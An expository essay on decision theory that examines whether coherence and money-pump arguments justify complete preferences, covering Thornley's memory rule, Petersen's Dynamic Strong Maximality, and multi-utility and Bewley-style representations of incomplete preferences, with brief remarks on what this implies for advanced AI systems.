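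Suppose someone planning a day out scores a hike at 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and a museum at 0 if it stays dry and 10 if it rains. Staying at home scores 4 either way. Neither outing beats staying at home in both kinds of weather, but tossing a coin between them has an expected score of 5 in both, so staying at home is dominated. It is also never the best choice, whatever the chance of rain. If we raise the score for staying at home to 6, nothing dominates it, and it becomes the best choice whenever the chance of rain is between 40 and 60 percent. Someone who then stays at home acts as if she believed the chance of rain was in that range.

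In the general proof, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its scores in the different states. If no available rule dominates the one the agent uses, a flat surface (a hyperplane) separates the available points from the points that would dominate the agent's rule. The slope of that surface gives the probabilities.

The theorem therefore derives probabilities from scores, but it assumes the scores. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* makes the same criticism. Even the coin toss was worth 5 only because we had assumed that the scores were utilities, which can be averaged. Thornley points out that without Completeness there is no utility function, so the proof has no coordinates, separating surface or probabilities. If one plan gives the woman the cello when it rains and another gives her the boat, we have no numbers to plot.

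Wald's version of the theorem is also limited to problems in which the set of possible states is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), according to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016). *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) explains that in more general problems, some admissible rules are only limits of rules that minimize expected loss. But with gaps in preferences, the proof fails even when there are just two states and three plans.

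### A theorem that does yield a complete ranking

Thornley's list leaves out a theorem that comes closer to supporting the argument. The economist Peter Hammond published it in 1988 in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. Hammond models decisions as trees, in which the agent chooses at some points and chance or an unknown state of the world determines what happens at others. He derives a complete and transitive ranking from assumptions about how an agent behaves in every such tree.

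One assumption is that the results an agent may end up with depend only on which results the tree offers, not on the tree's shape. Another is that the agent treats the remaining part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole tree. To see why these assumptions exclude gaps, we can offer the woman the cello (A), the boat (B) and the cello less $10 (A-) in three orders. The last column lists what she might be permitted to end up with if she ignores the past at her second choice.

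| She can take now | Or go on to choose between | Possible sets of permitted results |
|---|---|---|
| A | B and A- | A alone; B and A-; or all three |
| A- | A and B | A- alone; A and B; or all three |
| B | A and A- | B alone; A alone; or A and B |

All three trees offer the same results, so Hammond's assumptions require the same set of permitted results in each. The only set compatible with both of the first two trees is the one containing all three results, and the last tree rules that set out. An agent with this gap must therefore break one of the assumptions.

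If she uses foresight and follows the memory rule, she may end up with the cello or the boat in every tree, but never with the cello less $10. Her results then depend only on what is on offer. She still breaks the other assumption, because in the first tree she refuses the cello less $10 only because she had turned down the cello. That assumption is close to Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability, and it requires more than avoiding dominated strategies.

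### Having to choose something

If Completeness followed from the fact that an agent has to choose something, no theorem would be needed. The sweetening test already counts against that inference, but one reader of *There are no coherence theorems* argued that an AI system's code or weights must contain some procedure that determines how it chooses between any two options.

That is true, but the procedure could be to choose at random between the cello and the boat, whether or not $10 is added to the cello. If the random choices reflect a lack of preference, and the system always takes the cello with $10 over the cello alone, the three-line proof still applies.

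The same reader thought this pattern unlikely in an advanced system, which would presumably put some thought into which option was more valuable. This forecast may be right, but it is about what such a system would do with gaps in its preferences and doesn't show that gaps are impossible. Another reader said gaps might persist because comparing everything could take too much computation, and because a system that learned its values from people might learn their gaps too.

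### Why the memory rule never conflicts with a preference

Thornley also argues that the claim such a theorem would prove is false. Agents with gaps can avoid dominated strategies by following the memory rule: never choose an option you strictly disprefer to one you have already turned down. If the woman could have had something better than what she ends up with, she must have turned it down at some point, and from then on the rule would have forbidden her to choose the worse option.

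It is harder to show that, unlike Mr. S., she never has to refuse something she prefers in order to follow the rule. Thornley's proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance what she will be offered, and that she can predict her later choices and take them into account.

1. At least one of Y and Z is no worse than X by her preferences. If both were worse, she would have foreseen this and taken X.
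2. Suppose the rule forbids Y because she prefers X to Y. She must then take Z, which goes against her preferences only if she prefers Y to Z.
3. In that case she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and by transitivity she prefers X to Z. Both Y and Z are then worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

The proof extends to larger trees because anything she prefers to a permitted option is also permitted. Suppose the rule permits X and she prefers Y to X. If the rule forbade Y, she would have already turned down some Z that she prefers to Y. By transitivity she would also prefer Z to X, so the rule would have forbidden X too. She can therefore always aim for a permitted option to which she prefers nothing else within reach, and the options she turns down on the way will not rule it out.

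The rule has to allow for luck. Suppose she turns down $50 for a lottery ticket with an even chance of $200, and the ticket loses. Someone now offers her $49. The original rule forbids her to accept, because $49 is worse than the $50 she turned down, so she would end up with nothing. After a reader pointed out a case of this kind, Thornley restricted the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice. Under the restricted rule, she can take the $49. She still ends up with less than she could have had, but bad luck gives her no reason to change her preferences.

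The rule can also fail when an offer is unexpected. She might give up the cello because she expects a choice between the cello with $10 and the cello less $10, and then find that the real choice is between losing $10 and losing $20. But filling the gaps in her preferences would not have helped, since a person with complete preferences could make the same mistake.

Gustafsson's premise is that the past should not affect a choice. To use his argument to forecast how AI will behave, we would have to assume that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have passed up. Thornley points out that this assumption is false if any advanced system follows the memory rule.

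### Whether the dispute is only about words

Many readers objected to Thornley's title, since the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is a theorem about a kind of coherence. One reader compared the title to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem do not always hold. Others preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, under which a coherence theorem shows that agents that avoid some kind of self-defeating behavior are consistent in some way.

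Thornley was willing to let people use the term as they liked. He argued that every way of filling in the looser definition gives a statement that is either unproved or too weak to show that advanced systems will maximize expected utility. This seems right, though the title is easy to misread. Anyone who accepts Completeness and Transitivity can still use the Complete Class Theorem, but needs a separate argument for Completeness.

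Yudkowsky pressed Thornley for a concrete case of an agent that does something incoherent without being dominated. Without one, he argued, you might as well say the theorem doesn't apply to a rock because a rock has no preferences. Thornley answered that we can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, and he described an agent with a gap in its preferences. The woman's behavior gives a fuller answer. On Monday she swaps her cello for a boat and refuses to pay $10 to swap back. On Tuesday, in a separate deal with no earlier offer, she chooses a cello minus $10 over a boat. She never ends up with less than she could have had, and no single way of scoring outcomes fits all her permitted choices.

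Yudkowsky added that agents are also dominated when they pass up free money. But a gap in an agent's preferences need not make it do that. As another reader observed, someone who can't compare an apple with a banana may still gladly swap the apple for the banana and $10,000.

### What is left without Completeness

We can still prove weaker theorems. For example, if an agent has a fixed price for every swap and nobody can profit by leading it around a circle of swaps, its preferences contain no cycles. This rules out Mr. S.'s preferences but not the woman's, since she could demand $5 to swap the cello for the boat and $5 to swap it back, and nobody could profit from her that way.

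Another reader conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it picked a utility function at random before each game and then maximized it. Thornley replied that this roughly matched a known theorem. One could call that theorem a coherence theorem with a broader notion of utility, but it would not identify a single function for the agent to maximize. The theorem also starts from axioms about preferences, so someone would still have to show that agents that violate them pursue dominated strategies.

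Transitivity is a better candidate for a money-pump defense. Gustafsson's pump for it doesn't work on someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, so one reader proposed another. Suppose a woman prefers a cello to a piano and a piano to a boat, but has a gap between the cello and the boat. A dealer lets her choose the cello or the boat for free. If she takes the boat, he will offer her the piano for a cent and then the cello for another cent. Without foresight, she may take the boat and then pay two cents for a cello she could have had for free. If she foresees these trades, she takes the cello at once.

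The reader who proposed this pump then changed it so the cello costs a cent at the start. The agent still takes it, because taking the boat would lead her to a cello that costs two. Yet if the dealer had offered no further trades, she might have taken the boat. She is paying a cent to avoid offers she could refuse, and the reader thought this was close enough to being dominated to justify keeping Transitivity. Thornley was inclined to call her behavior irrational, but noted that she never settles for something worse than another result she could have had. He also conceded that advanced systems may often not know what offers are coming, in which case the original pump works and gives them some reason to have transitive preferences.

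That concession does little to support Completeness. The woman whose only options are a cello and a boat, with a preferential gap between them, already has transitive strict preferences, even though her preferences are incomplete. Thornley's proof also assumes transitivity, so a money pump that pushes agents toward transitive preferences makes the memory rule easier for them to follow.

### A penny to avoid any risk

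Gustafsson's argument for Continuity relies on what he calls almost a money pump. Adam Bales uses a one-penny example to explain why this does not exploit an agent for a sure loss.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. Suppose also that it prefers A less a penny to B. The agent then prefers A less a penny to every such gamble. If it holds a gamble with a 10 percent risk of C, it will trade the gamble for A less a penny, and it will still pay the full penny if the risk is 0.01 percent or smaller. This isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent might have ended up with C if it had kept the gamble, but it looks foolish, and Bales calls it quasi-exploitation.

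He doubts that advanced AI systems would necessarily avoid it. A system that cares about suffering in proportion to the number of sufferers might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it. A swindler could promise such a system an infinite benefit in exchange for £100. But the system would also have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 would do more good elsewhere.

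Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for Completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how AI systems behave. Even if he is right, avoiding exploitation doesn't guarantee that an agent's preferences can be represented by a single number for each outcome. Mathematicians can model an agent that satisfies every axiom except Continuity by giving each option a list of numbers, in which a later number matters only when all the earlier ones are tied.

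## Formal results on avoiding loss without complete preferences

Thornley's proof covers a single rule, which applies only until some uncertainty is resolved. More general results show how ordered an agent's choices must be to avoid losses, and what happens when chance is involved.

### Avoiding losses without a ranking

In 2001, the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden examined whether money-pump arguments justify the standard assumptions about consistent behavior. They set two requirements. Roughly, an agent is invulnerable if no series of trades can bring it a sure loss, and maximally opportunist if it never passes up a sure gain. The second requirement rules out agents that escape every money pump by refusing every trade, even an offer of free money. Cubitt and Sugden proved that an agent can meet both requirements while satisfying none of those assumptions.

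For example, a man who chooses by whim might take a cello over a piano, a piano over a boat, and a boat over a cello. No ranking fits these choices, because they go in a circle. But before he starts trading, he lists every result he could end up with and crosses out any that gives him the same item as another result but less money. He then trades toward whichever remaining result he fancies. As a result, he never pays $10 to end up with the cello he started with, and he never passes up free money.

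Cubitt and Sugden also presented two conditions under which a maximally opportunist agent's choices fit a complete and transitive ranking. The choices then also obey the sure-thing principle: if two options differ only in what happens when it rains, the choice between them depends only on what happens when it rains. Together, the two conditions must require more than avoiding losses, because the whimsical man avoids losses and has no ranking. Hammond's theorem also assumes more than avoiding losses, since the woman with the cello can break one of its assumptions without losing anything.

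The whimsical man protects only his money, but the woman has preferences, so she needs a rule that never leaves her with something she likes less than what she could have had. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) proposes such a rule and proves that it works in a wide range of cases. Petersen was motivated by Thornley's proposal to give AI systems preferential gaps so that they will be willing to shut down, a design that would be less promising if the gaps made them waste resources.

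Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it. An opportunistic agent also escapes non-forcing pumps, so by its own preferences it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Petersen calls an agent "invulnerable" if it is both, while Cubitt and Sugden use the word for a weaker condition.

### Order without transitivity

Petersen's results don't require transitive preferences. They require a weaker condition that the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed in 1976, now known as Suzumura consistency. It allows no cycle of "at least as good as" that contains a strict preference:

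If X₁ ≽ X₂, X₂ ≽ X₃, and so on up to Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

Mr. S. violates this condition because his preferences among the three posts form a cycle. The woman with the cello satisfies it, as does a collector who prefers a cello to a piano and a piano to a boat but has a gap between the cello and the boat. The collector's preferences are not transitive, since transitivity would require her to prefer the cello to the boat, but they contain no cycle.

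The gaps in an agent's preferences can be filled to give a complete, transitive ranking if and only if those preferences are Suzumura consistent. If the preferences are already complete, Suzumura consistency makes them transitive, so Suzumura consistency and transitivity differ only when there are gaps.

An agent with gaps also needs a way to choose from a set of options. The usual rule, maximality, allows any option to which the agent strictly prefers nothing else in the set. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes a stricter one, strong maximality, which works by elimination:

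1. Cross out every option that is strictly worse than another.
2. Cross out every remaining option that the agent ranks equal to one already crossed out, and repeat until nothing more goes.

Suppose a camper is indifferent between a red canoe and a blue one and prefers a tent to the blue canoe, but has a gap between the tent and the red canoe. Maximality lets him take either the tent or the red canoe. Strong maximality permits only the tent, because the red canoe is no better than something he would reject. If his preferences were transitive, he would prefer the tent to both canoes, and both rules would permit only the tent. The two rules therefore differ only when preferences are not transitive.

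Bradley proves that strong maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent. If we offer Mr. S. his three posts, which form a cycle, the rule crosses out each of them because he prefers another to it. If one link in a cycle is a tie, the rule's second step crosses out the tied option because it is equal to one already crossed out. Without such a cycle, we can fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences and take the top-ranked option. Nothing is strictly better than that option, and it can't be equal to anything the rule has crossed out, so it survives.

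### Comparing whole plans

A rule for a single choice doesn't protect the woman in the Single-Souring Money Pump. Once she has swapped her cello for the boat, she chooses between the boat and the cello less $10, and strong maximality allows both. Petersen therefore applies the rule to plans, which specify what the agent will do at every point it might reach, and adds a condition about the past. Under the resulting rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), an agent may follow a plan if:

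- the plan is strongly maximal among those still open, and
- the agent did not, at an earlier point, strictly prefer another available plan to it.

The agent uses the second condition only to choose among plans that the first condition allows. Petersen points out that DSM therefore never requires an agent to act against its preferences.

At the start of the Single-Souring Money Pump, the woman has three available plans. She can keep the cello, swap it for the boat and stop there, or swap it for the boat and then buy the cello back for $10. She prefers the first plan to the third, so DSM excludes the third, both at the start and after the swap. The memory rule also excludes it.

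The two rules give different results when the dealer offers something better. In the single-sweetening pump, the woman can take a cello now, which ends the dealing, or move on and choose between a boat and the cello with $10 added. She has a gap between the boat and either version of the cello. If she takes the cello at once, she misses $10 she could have had for free. The memory rule allows this because she has turned down nothing before her first choice, and once she takes the cello she has no later choice for the rule to constrain.

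Under DSM, she compares the plans before she starts. Taking the cello at once is strictly worse than moving on and taking the cello with $10, so she has to move on. After that, she may take either the cello with $10 or the boat.

| Plan | Memory rule by itself | DSM |
|---|---|---|
| **Souring:** keep the cello | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Souring:** swap it for the boat and stop | Allowed | Allowed |
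| **Souring:** swap it, then buy it back for $10 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| **Sweetening:** take the cello at once | Allowed | Forbidden |
| **Sweetening:** move on and take the boat | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Sweetening:** move on and take the cello with $10 | Allowed | Allowed |

Thornley's argument gets around this difficulty by adding foresight to the memory rule. DSM builds the foresight into the rule itself.

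The woman's choices in the single-sweetening pump could also be made by someone with complete preferences who ranks the boat equal to the cello with $10, and both above the plain cello. But suppose the dealer adds a third option, the boat with $10, to her second choice. Someone with that ranking would have to take the boat with $10. DSM still lets the woman take the cello with $10, because she has a gap between the cello with $10 and the boat with $10.

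She is also safe in Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump. She can end up with the cello, the cello less $10, the cello less $20, the boat, or the boat less $10. She prefers the cello to the cello less either amount, and the boat to the boat less $10. DSM therefore requires her to refuse the first two offers. It then allows her either to take the boat or to refuse both remaining offers and keep her cello. As with the memory rule, her choice under DSM depends on the boat she has passed up, so DSM conflicts with Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability.

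Plans also remove the need for Thornley's exception about luck. Under his revised rule, the woman who turned down $50 for a lottery ticket that then lost may accept $49 afterward because the draw has resolved some uncertainty. Suppose she knew from the start that she would be offered $49 if the ticket lost. When she chose the ticket, she planned to collect $200 if it won and $49 if it lost, and she didn't prefer $50 to that plan. DSM therefore allows her to take the $49, and requires it because the alternative is nothing.

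### What Petersen proves

Petersen's first six propositions cover different ways of handling a series of choices.

| Proposition | Kind of chooser | Chance events | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic | None | Strong maximality | No forcing money pump works. |
| 2 | Naive | None | DSM | The agent ends with an undominated result. |
| 3 | Naive | Only those whose probability doesn't depend on later plans | DSM | Acceptable plans stay acceptable, and no others become so. |
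| 4 | Sophisticated | None needed | Strong maximality | The agent may pass up a sure gain. |
| 5 | Sophisticated | None | DSM | The agent ends with an undominated result. |
| 6 | Sophisticated | Any | DSM | What the agent may do later matches what it may plan now. |

Proposition 1 follows almost directly from Suzumura consistency. To force a loss on a myopic agent, a dealer has to offer it a series of trades that it strictly prefers to make but that leaves it with something it likes less than what it started with. Those trades would require a cycle of strict preferences, and a Suzumura consistent agent has none. This doesn't refute Gustafsson, because his Precaution Money Pump forces the woman to pay only if she accepts his principle of precaution in addition to having her preferences.

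A myopic agent can still stumble into a loss that its preferences merely allow, so Proposition 2 concerns a naive agent, which reviews all the open plans at each step and chooses again. If this agent follows DSM, any plan it accepts at the start remains acceptable as it proceeds, because a plan that is acceptable when compared with many others is also acceptable when compared with fewer. Conversely, any plan it later finds acceptable was also acceptable at the start. The condition about the past guarantees this converse. Without it, the woman could buy back her cello for $10 once the free cello was out of reach. An agent using DSM can therefore reach every result that strong maximality allows at the start, and no others. Petersen finds this unsurprising when the agent knows exactly what will happen.

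Proposition 3 extends the result to chance events under three assumptions. The first concerns how the agent evaluates a plan that passes through a chance event. For an agent with complete preferences, the value of the plan is the average of what it leads to, weighted by probability:

V(plan) = Σ P(eₖ) · V(what the agent will do if eₖ happens)

For an agent with gaps in its preferences, Petersen uses a set of value functions and counts one plan as better than another only when it is better according to all of them. The second assumption is that preferences between plans don't change as the agent carries them out. The third, plan-independent probabilities, is that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

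Rain meets the third assumption because the woman's plans for a wet afternoon don't affect the weather, but other people's decisions may not meet it. Suppose a dealer who is a good judge of character will hand over a boat today only if he thinks the woman will bring him $10 tomorrow. She would gladly pay $10 for the boat. She will probably get it if she plans to pay, and probably won't if she plans to cheat him. Once she has the boat, however, she would rather keep her money. She no longer likes her original plan best, and a naive agent doesn't foresee this change. Complete preferences would not help, because the problem comes from choosing naively.

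Proposition 6 drops the third assumption and instead assumes that the agent is sophisticated. The woman now predicts that she won't pay and chooses only among plans that she would carry out. She never has to abandon a plan, but she probably doesn't get the boat either. She would do better if she could hold herself to her promise. The proposition therefore guarantees only that she does no worse than she would under another plan she would actually follow, which is weaker than guaranteeing the best available result. Again, the same is true of people without gaps.

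Resolute agents, who choose a plan and stick to it, avoid dominated plans almost by definition, so Petersen gives no formal proof for them. But a resolute agent, unlike one following DSM, may later have to act against its preferences.

### A sure gain that backward induction misses

Proposition 4, the one negative result, shows that sophistication and strong maximality are not enough, even with a procedure Rabinowicz devised for agents that can't predict how they will settle a tie. An agent using this procedure splits the problem into versions, each with a different later choice, solves them separately and picks the solution it likes best.

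The collector can take a boat now, or move on and choose between a cello and a piano. Working backward, she sees that she would choose the cello, because she prefers it to the piano. So at her first choice she compares the boat with the cello. She has a preferential gap between them, so she may take the boat, even though she prefers the piano to the boat and could have had the piano.

The piano would have ruled out the boat, but she had eliminated the piano when she compared it with the cello. If the dealer had shown her all three items at once, strong maximality would have ruled out the boat and the piano, leaving only the cello. When she sees only the boat and the cello, the rule allows both. Petersen attributes the failure to the rule's dependence on which options are present, combined with backward induction comparing only a few options at a time. The woman with the original gap between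 her cello and the boat would not make this mistake, because her strict preferences are transitive.

DSM fixes it by comparing the boat with every plan available at the start, including the one that leads to the piano. Proposition 5 shows that an agent combining DSM with backward induction and Rabinowicz's procedure always reaches a result that strong maximality would have allowed from the full list of plans.

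These propositions show that DSM is sufficient to avoid losses, but a more permissive rule might be too. Petersen takes up this question in a later article, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, which Petersen lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the article characterizes the most permissive preference-based rule of its kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences. It starts from a possible conflict between two common views. One is that rationality does not require complete preferences, as the economist Robert Aumann held, and the other is that rationality requires people to be consistent over time.

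### Known offers, stable tastes and free planning

Proposition 1 requires no knowledge of the future, but the other five assume that the agent knows which choices it may face, or at least has beliefs about all of them. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* likewise assumes that the agent knows the offers in advance. Someone who doesn't know what is coming can miss a gain under any rule. In the single-sweetening pump, the woman might believe that moving on leads only to the boat. DSM then allows her to take the cello at once, and she will regret it when she learns about the extra $10. But a person with complete preferences who ranks the boat equal to the plain cello might do the same, so Petersen attributes the loss to ignorance.

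Unexpected offers do more harm to people whose preferences are not transitive. Suppose the collector thinks she is choosing only between a cello and a boat. She takes the boat, and the dealer unexpectedly offers to exchange it for a piano. She prefers the piano to the boat, but she also prefers the cello she just turned down to the piano. If her preferences had been transitive, she would have preferred the cello to the boat and taken it. Petersen therefore requires transitivity when new offers may appear, which fits Thornley's concession about unforeseen offers. This leaves open whether repeated choices would narrow the gaps in an agent's preferences in practice, an effect known as trammelling.

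The assumption of stable preferences also matters. Suppose the woman swaps her cello for the boat, gets seasick, and would now give up the boat and $10 to have the cello back. If she makes that trade, she has paid $10 for her own cello. If she doesn't, she keeps something she likes less than what she could have. No rule can both follow her new preference and spare her the loss. Petersen also assumes that agents have exact probabilities, so that gaps in their preferences come only from how they value things. The proofs for uncertain cases don't cover someone who can't compare two gambles because she has no definite idea how likely each is to pay off.

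Finally, these theorems ignore the time and computation that planning takes. Petersen places no limit on the size of a decision tree, but a series of 20 offers, each of which the agent can accept or refuse, has more than a million possible courses of action. An agent with complete preferences also has to look ahead, since otherwise it may take the plain cello and miss the $10.

Someone with complete and transitive preferences can avoid this kind of loss without remembering her past choices. Suppose she swaps a cello for a boat because she likes the boat at least as much. She must then prefer the boat to the cello minus $10, so she will refuse to pay $10 to swap back, even if she has forgotten she ever owned the cello. The woman with the gap in her preferences has to remember the cello, or at least remember that she planned to stop at the boat. If she forgets both, nothing in her preferences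 will keep her from paying the $10.

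## Incomplete preferences as sets of utility functions

To extend DSM to chance events, Petersen described an agent with gaps by a set of value functions instead of one. Economists have proved that such a set exists whenever an agent's preferences satisfy suitable versions of the expected utility axioms other than completeness. This set of utility functions is called a multi-utility representation. The agent regards one option as at least as good as another exactly when the first scores at least as high on every function in the set.

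### Two scores for fruit

Suppose a shopper likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate for exchanging one for the other. We can describe her with two functions, where a is the number of apples and o the number of oranges:

u₁ = 2a + o

u₂ = a + 2o

The function u₁ gives 2 points per apple and 1 per orange, while u₂ gives 1 point per apple and 2 per orange. The shopper strictly prefers one bundle to another if the first scores at least as high on both functions and higher on at least one. A bundle of four apples and four oranges scores 12 on both.

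| Bundle | u₁ | u₂ | Compared with four of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 apples, 4 oranges | 14 | 13 | Preferred |
| 6 apples, 3 oranges | 15 | 12 | Preferred |
| 5 apples, 3 oranges | 13 | 11 | Gap |
| 3 apples, 5 oranges | 11 | 13 | Gap |
| 5 apples, 2 oranges | 12 | 9 | Dispreferred |

If one bundle has more apples and fewer oranges than another, she prefers it when she gets at least two extra apples for each missing orange. She prefers the other bundle when she gets half an extra apple or less for each missing orange. Between those two rates she has a gap, and it passes the sweetening test. If we add half an apple to the bundle of five apples and three oranges, it scores 14 and 11.5, and she still has no preference between it and four of each.

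We can fill the gaps in her preferences by taking a weighted sum of the two scores. With equal weights the total is 3a + 3o, which ranks bundles by the number of pieces of fruit. If u₁ counts double, the total is 5a + 4o, and an apple is worth a quarter more than an orange. Any positive weights give a completion, because a bundle that scores at least as high on both functions and higher on one also has a higher total. By varying the weights, we can value an apple at anything between half an orange and two oranges. Both weights must be positive, because neither function alone is a completion of her preferences. For example, u₁ gives five apples and two oranges the same score as four of each, although she prefers four of each.

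### From Aumann to the unanimity theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted Completeness. They suggested replacing the single utility number with several but didn't develop the idea, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recount in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Robert Aumann, who found Completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint," developed the first systematic theory of utility without it.

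Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept a single utility function but required less of it. If the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher score, but a higher score doesn't imply a preference. For the shopper, the total number of pieces of fruit is a function of this kind. Seven apples and two oranges make nine pieces and four of each make eight, but she has a gap between the two bundles. The function never contradicts her preferences, but it doesn't show where her gaps are. In a correction, Aumann (1964) withdrew one of the paper's theorems as originally stated. He showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as they do for the shopper, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

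A set of functions can record the gaps as well as the preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries have such a representation if they satisfy Transitivity and three other axioms:

- **Reflexivity:** Every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- **Independence:** p is at least as good as q exactly when this remains true after we mix both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.
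- **Continuity:** If each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and the sequences approach p and q, then p is at least as good as q.

The representation has the form

p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under lottery p, and U is the set of functions. If U contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility.

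The shopper's bundles illustrate why the theorem holds. Whether she accepts a change depends only on how many apples and oranges she gains or loses, so we can plot each change as a point. The acceptable changes form a wedge bounded by two straight lines, one for each utility function. Likewise, Independence implies that only the difference between two lotteries matters, and that the acceptable differences form a cone. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. A closed convex cone is the overlap of several half-spaces, each corresponding to a utility function. If the agent's preferences are complete, one half-space is enough.

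The theorem drops Completeness and replaces von Neumann and Morgenstern's Continuity with a different version. Their version implies that if the shopper prefers A to B and B to C, there must be a lottery that she prefers to B and that gives A with a high probability and C otherwise. Her preferences violate this when A is six apples and three oranges, B is four of each and C is three of each. A and B both score 12 on u₂, while C scores 9. Even a one-in-a-million chance of C lowers the lottery's expected score on u₂ below 12, so she has a gap between the lottery and B. With finitely many prizes, the two versions of Continuity are equivalent for complete preferences that satisfy the other axioms.

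The theorem of Dubra and colleagues also assumes that the set of prizes is a compact metric space, such as all sums of money from zero to a million dollars. They left open whether a similar result holds for an arbitrary set of prizes if each lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) proved that the result holds if the set of prizes is finite or countably infinite, but not if the set is uncountable. McCarthy and colleagues likewise found that a common weaker form of continuity is enough to guarantee a representation by a set of utility functions in countably many dimensions, but not always in uncountably many.

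### How far the set is unique

An ordinary utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit. A set of functions is somewhat less fixed, because we can add or remove some functions without changing the preferences. For example, the functions 4a + 2o + 5, a + 2o and a + o also describe the shopper's preferences. The first is twice u₁ plus a constant, the second is u₂, and the third adds no restriction because it is a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂.

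Dubra and colleagues showed that two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences if and only if the same functions can be made from each by rescaling, adding constants, forming weighted sums and taking limits of the results.

Positive weightings of u₁ and u₂ are therefore the only expected-utility completions of the shopper's preferences over lotteries, apart from added constants. Suppose a function v respects all these preferences. Adding v to the set would not change the preferences the set represents, so by the uniqueness result, v must be a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂ plus a constant. Both weights must be positive, since otherwise v would turn some of her strict preferences into ties.

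The theorem doesn't single out one of these completions as the natural one. Giving the two functions equal weight isn't a neutral compromise, because the result depends on how we scale them, and nothing in her preferences makes one scale more correct than another. If we had written 4a + 2o instead of u₁, equal weights would give 5a + 4o, which favors apples.

### Unsettled tastes and unsettled beliefs

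The shopper knows what each bundle contains. Other people have gaps because they don't know how likely something is. In 1986, Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped Completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty and added his rule of inertia. He wanted to make precise the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't. In Bewley's model the agent has one utility function u and a set P of probability distributions:

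f ≽ g if and only if E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in P.

Suppose a man thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 30 and 60 percent, and values small sums of money in proportion to their size. A ticket that pays $10 if it rains has an expected value between $3 and $6. He prefers the ticket to $2, prefers $7 to the ticket, and has a gap between the ticket and $4. Raising the $4 to $4.50 doesn't close the gap. Unlike the shopper's gaps, his would disappear if he learned the exact chance of rain, because he can rank all sums of money.

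*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the first problem indecisiveness in beliefs and the second indecisiveness in tastes. Many people have both. The philosopher Richard Bradley represents such a person with a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a utility function.

Pairs can record a connection between beliefs and tastes that two separate sets would lose. Suppose a woman relies on two friends. One puts the chance of rain at 60 percent and values fruit by u₁, while the other puts it at 30 percent and values fruit by u₂. She can have an apple, or a ticket for four oranges if it rains. The ticket's expected score is 2.4 for both friends, while the apple scores 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so she prefers the ticket. If we allowed every combination of the two probabilities and the two utility functions, we would also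 have to include 30 percent with u₁. That combination gives the ticket 1.2 and the apple 2, so she would have a gap.

*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015) explains that economists use additional axioms, called state independence, to split such a set into separate sets of probabilities and utilities. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation* (Duarte, 2026) applies the same idea to quantum theory by pairing each probability distribution with a quantum state.

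A set of functions may also reflect an observer's ignorance. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe methods that treat one option as "necessarily" preferred to another if every model that fits what a person has told us ranks it higher. If we know only that a shopper values an apple at between half an orange and two oranges, we get the same formula with u₁ and u₂, although she may have an exact exchange rate in mind. The sweetening test would show whether she does.

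### Relaxing unanimity

Changing "every" to "some" in Bewley's formula would make the preferences of the man with the ticket complete. He would then consider the ticket at least as good as a sum of money if at least one probability in his range supported it. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper proposed this model in 2011 under the name justifiable preferences, and Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) discuss it in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*. The model satisfies Completeness by treating options the man couldn't compare as ties, but it violates Transitivity. He would be indifferent between the ticket and $4, and between the ticket and $4.50, but would prefer $4.50 to $4.

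Nakamura and Yanagita study a broader class, generalized Bewley preferences, that includes both models. Suppose a person has several panels of advisers, each panel with its own range of probabilities. She regards one option as at least as good as another if any panel unanimously supports it. A single panel gives Bewley's model, and panels with one member each give justifiable preferences. In intermediate cases, her preferences may be neither complete nor transitive.

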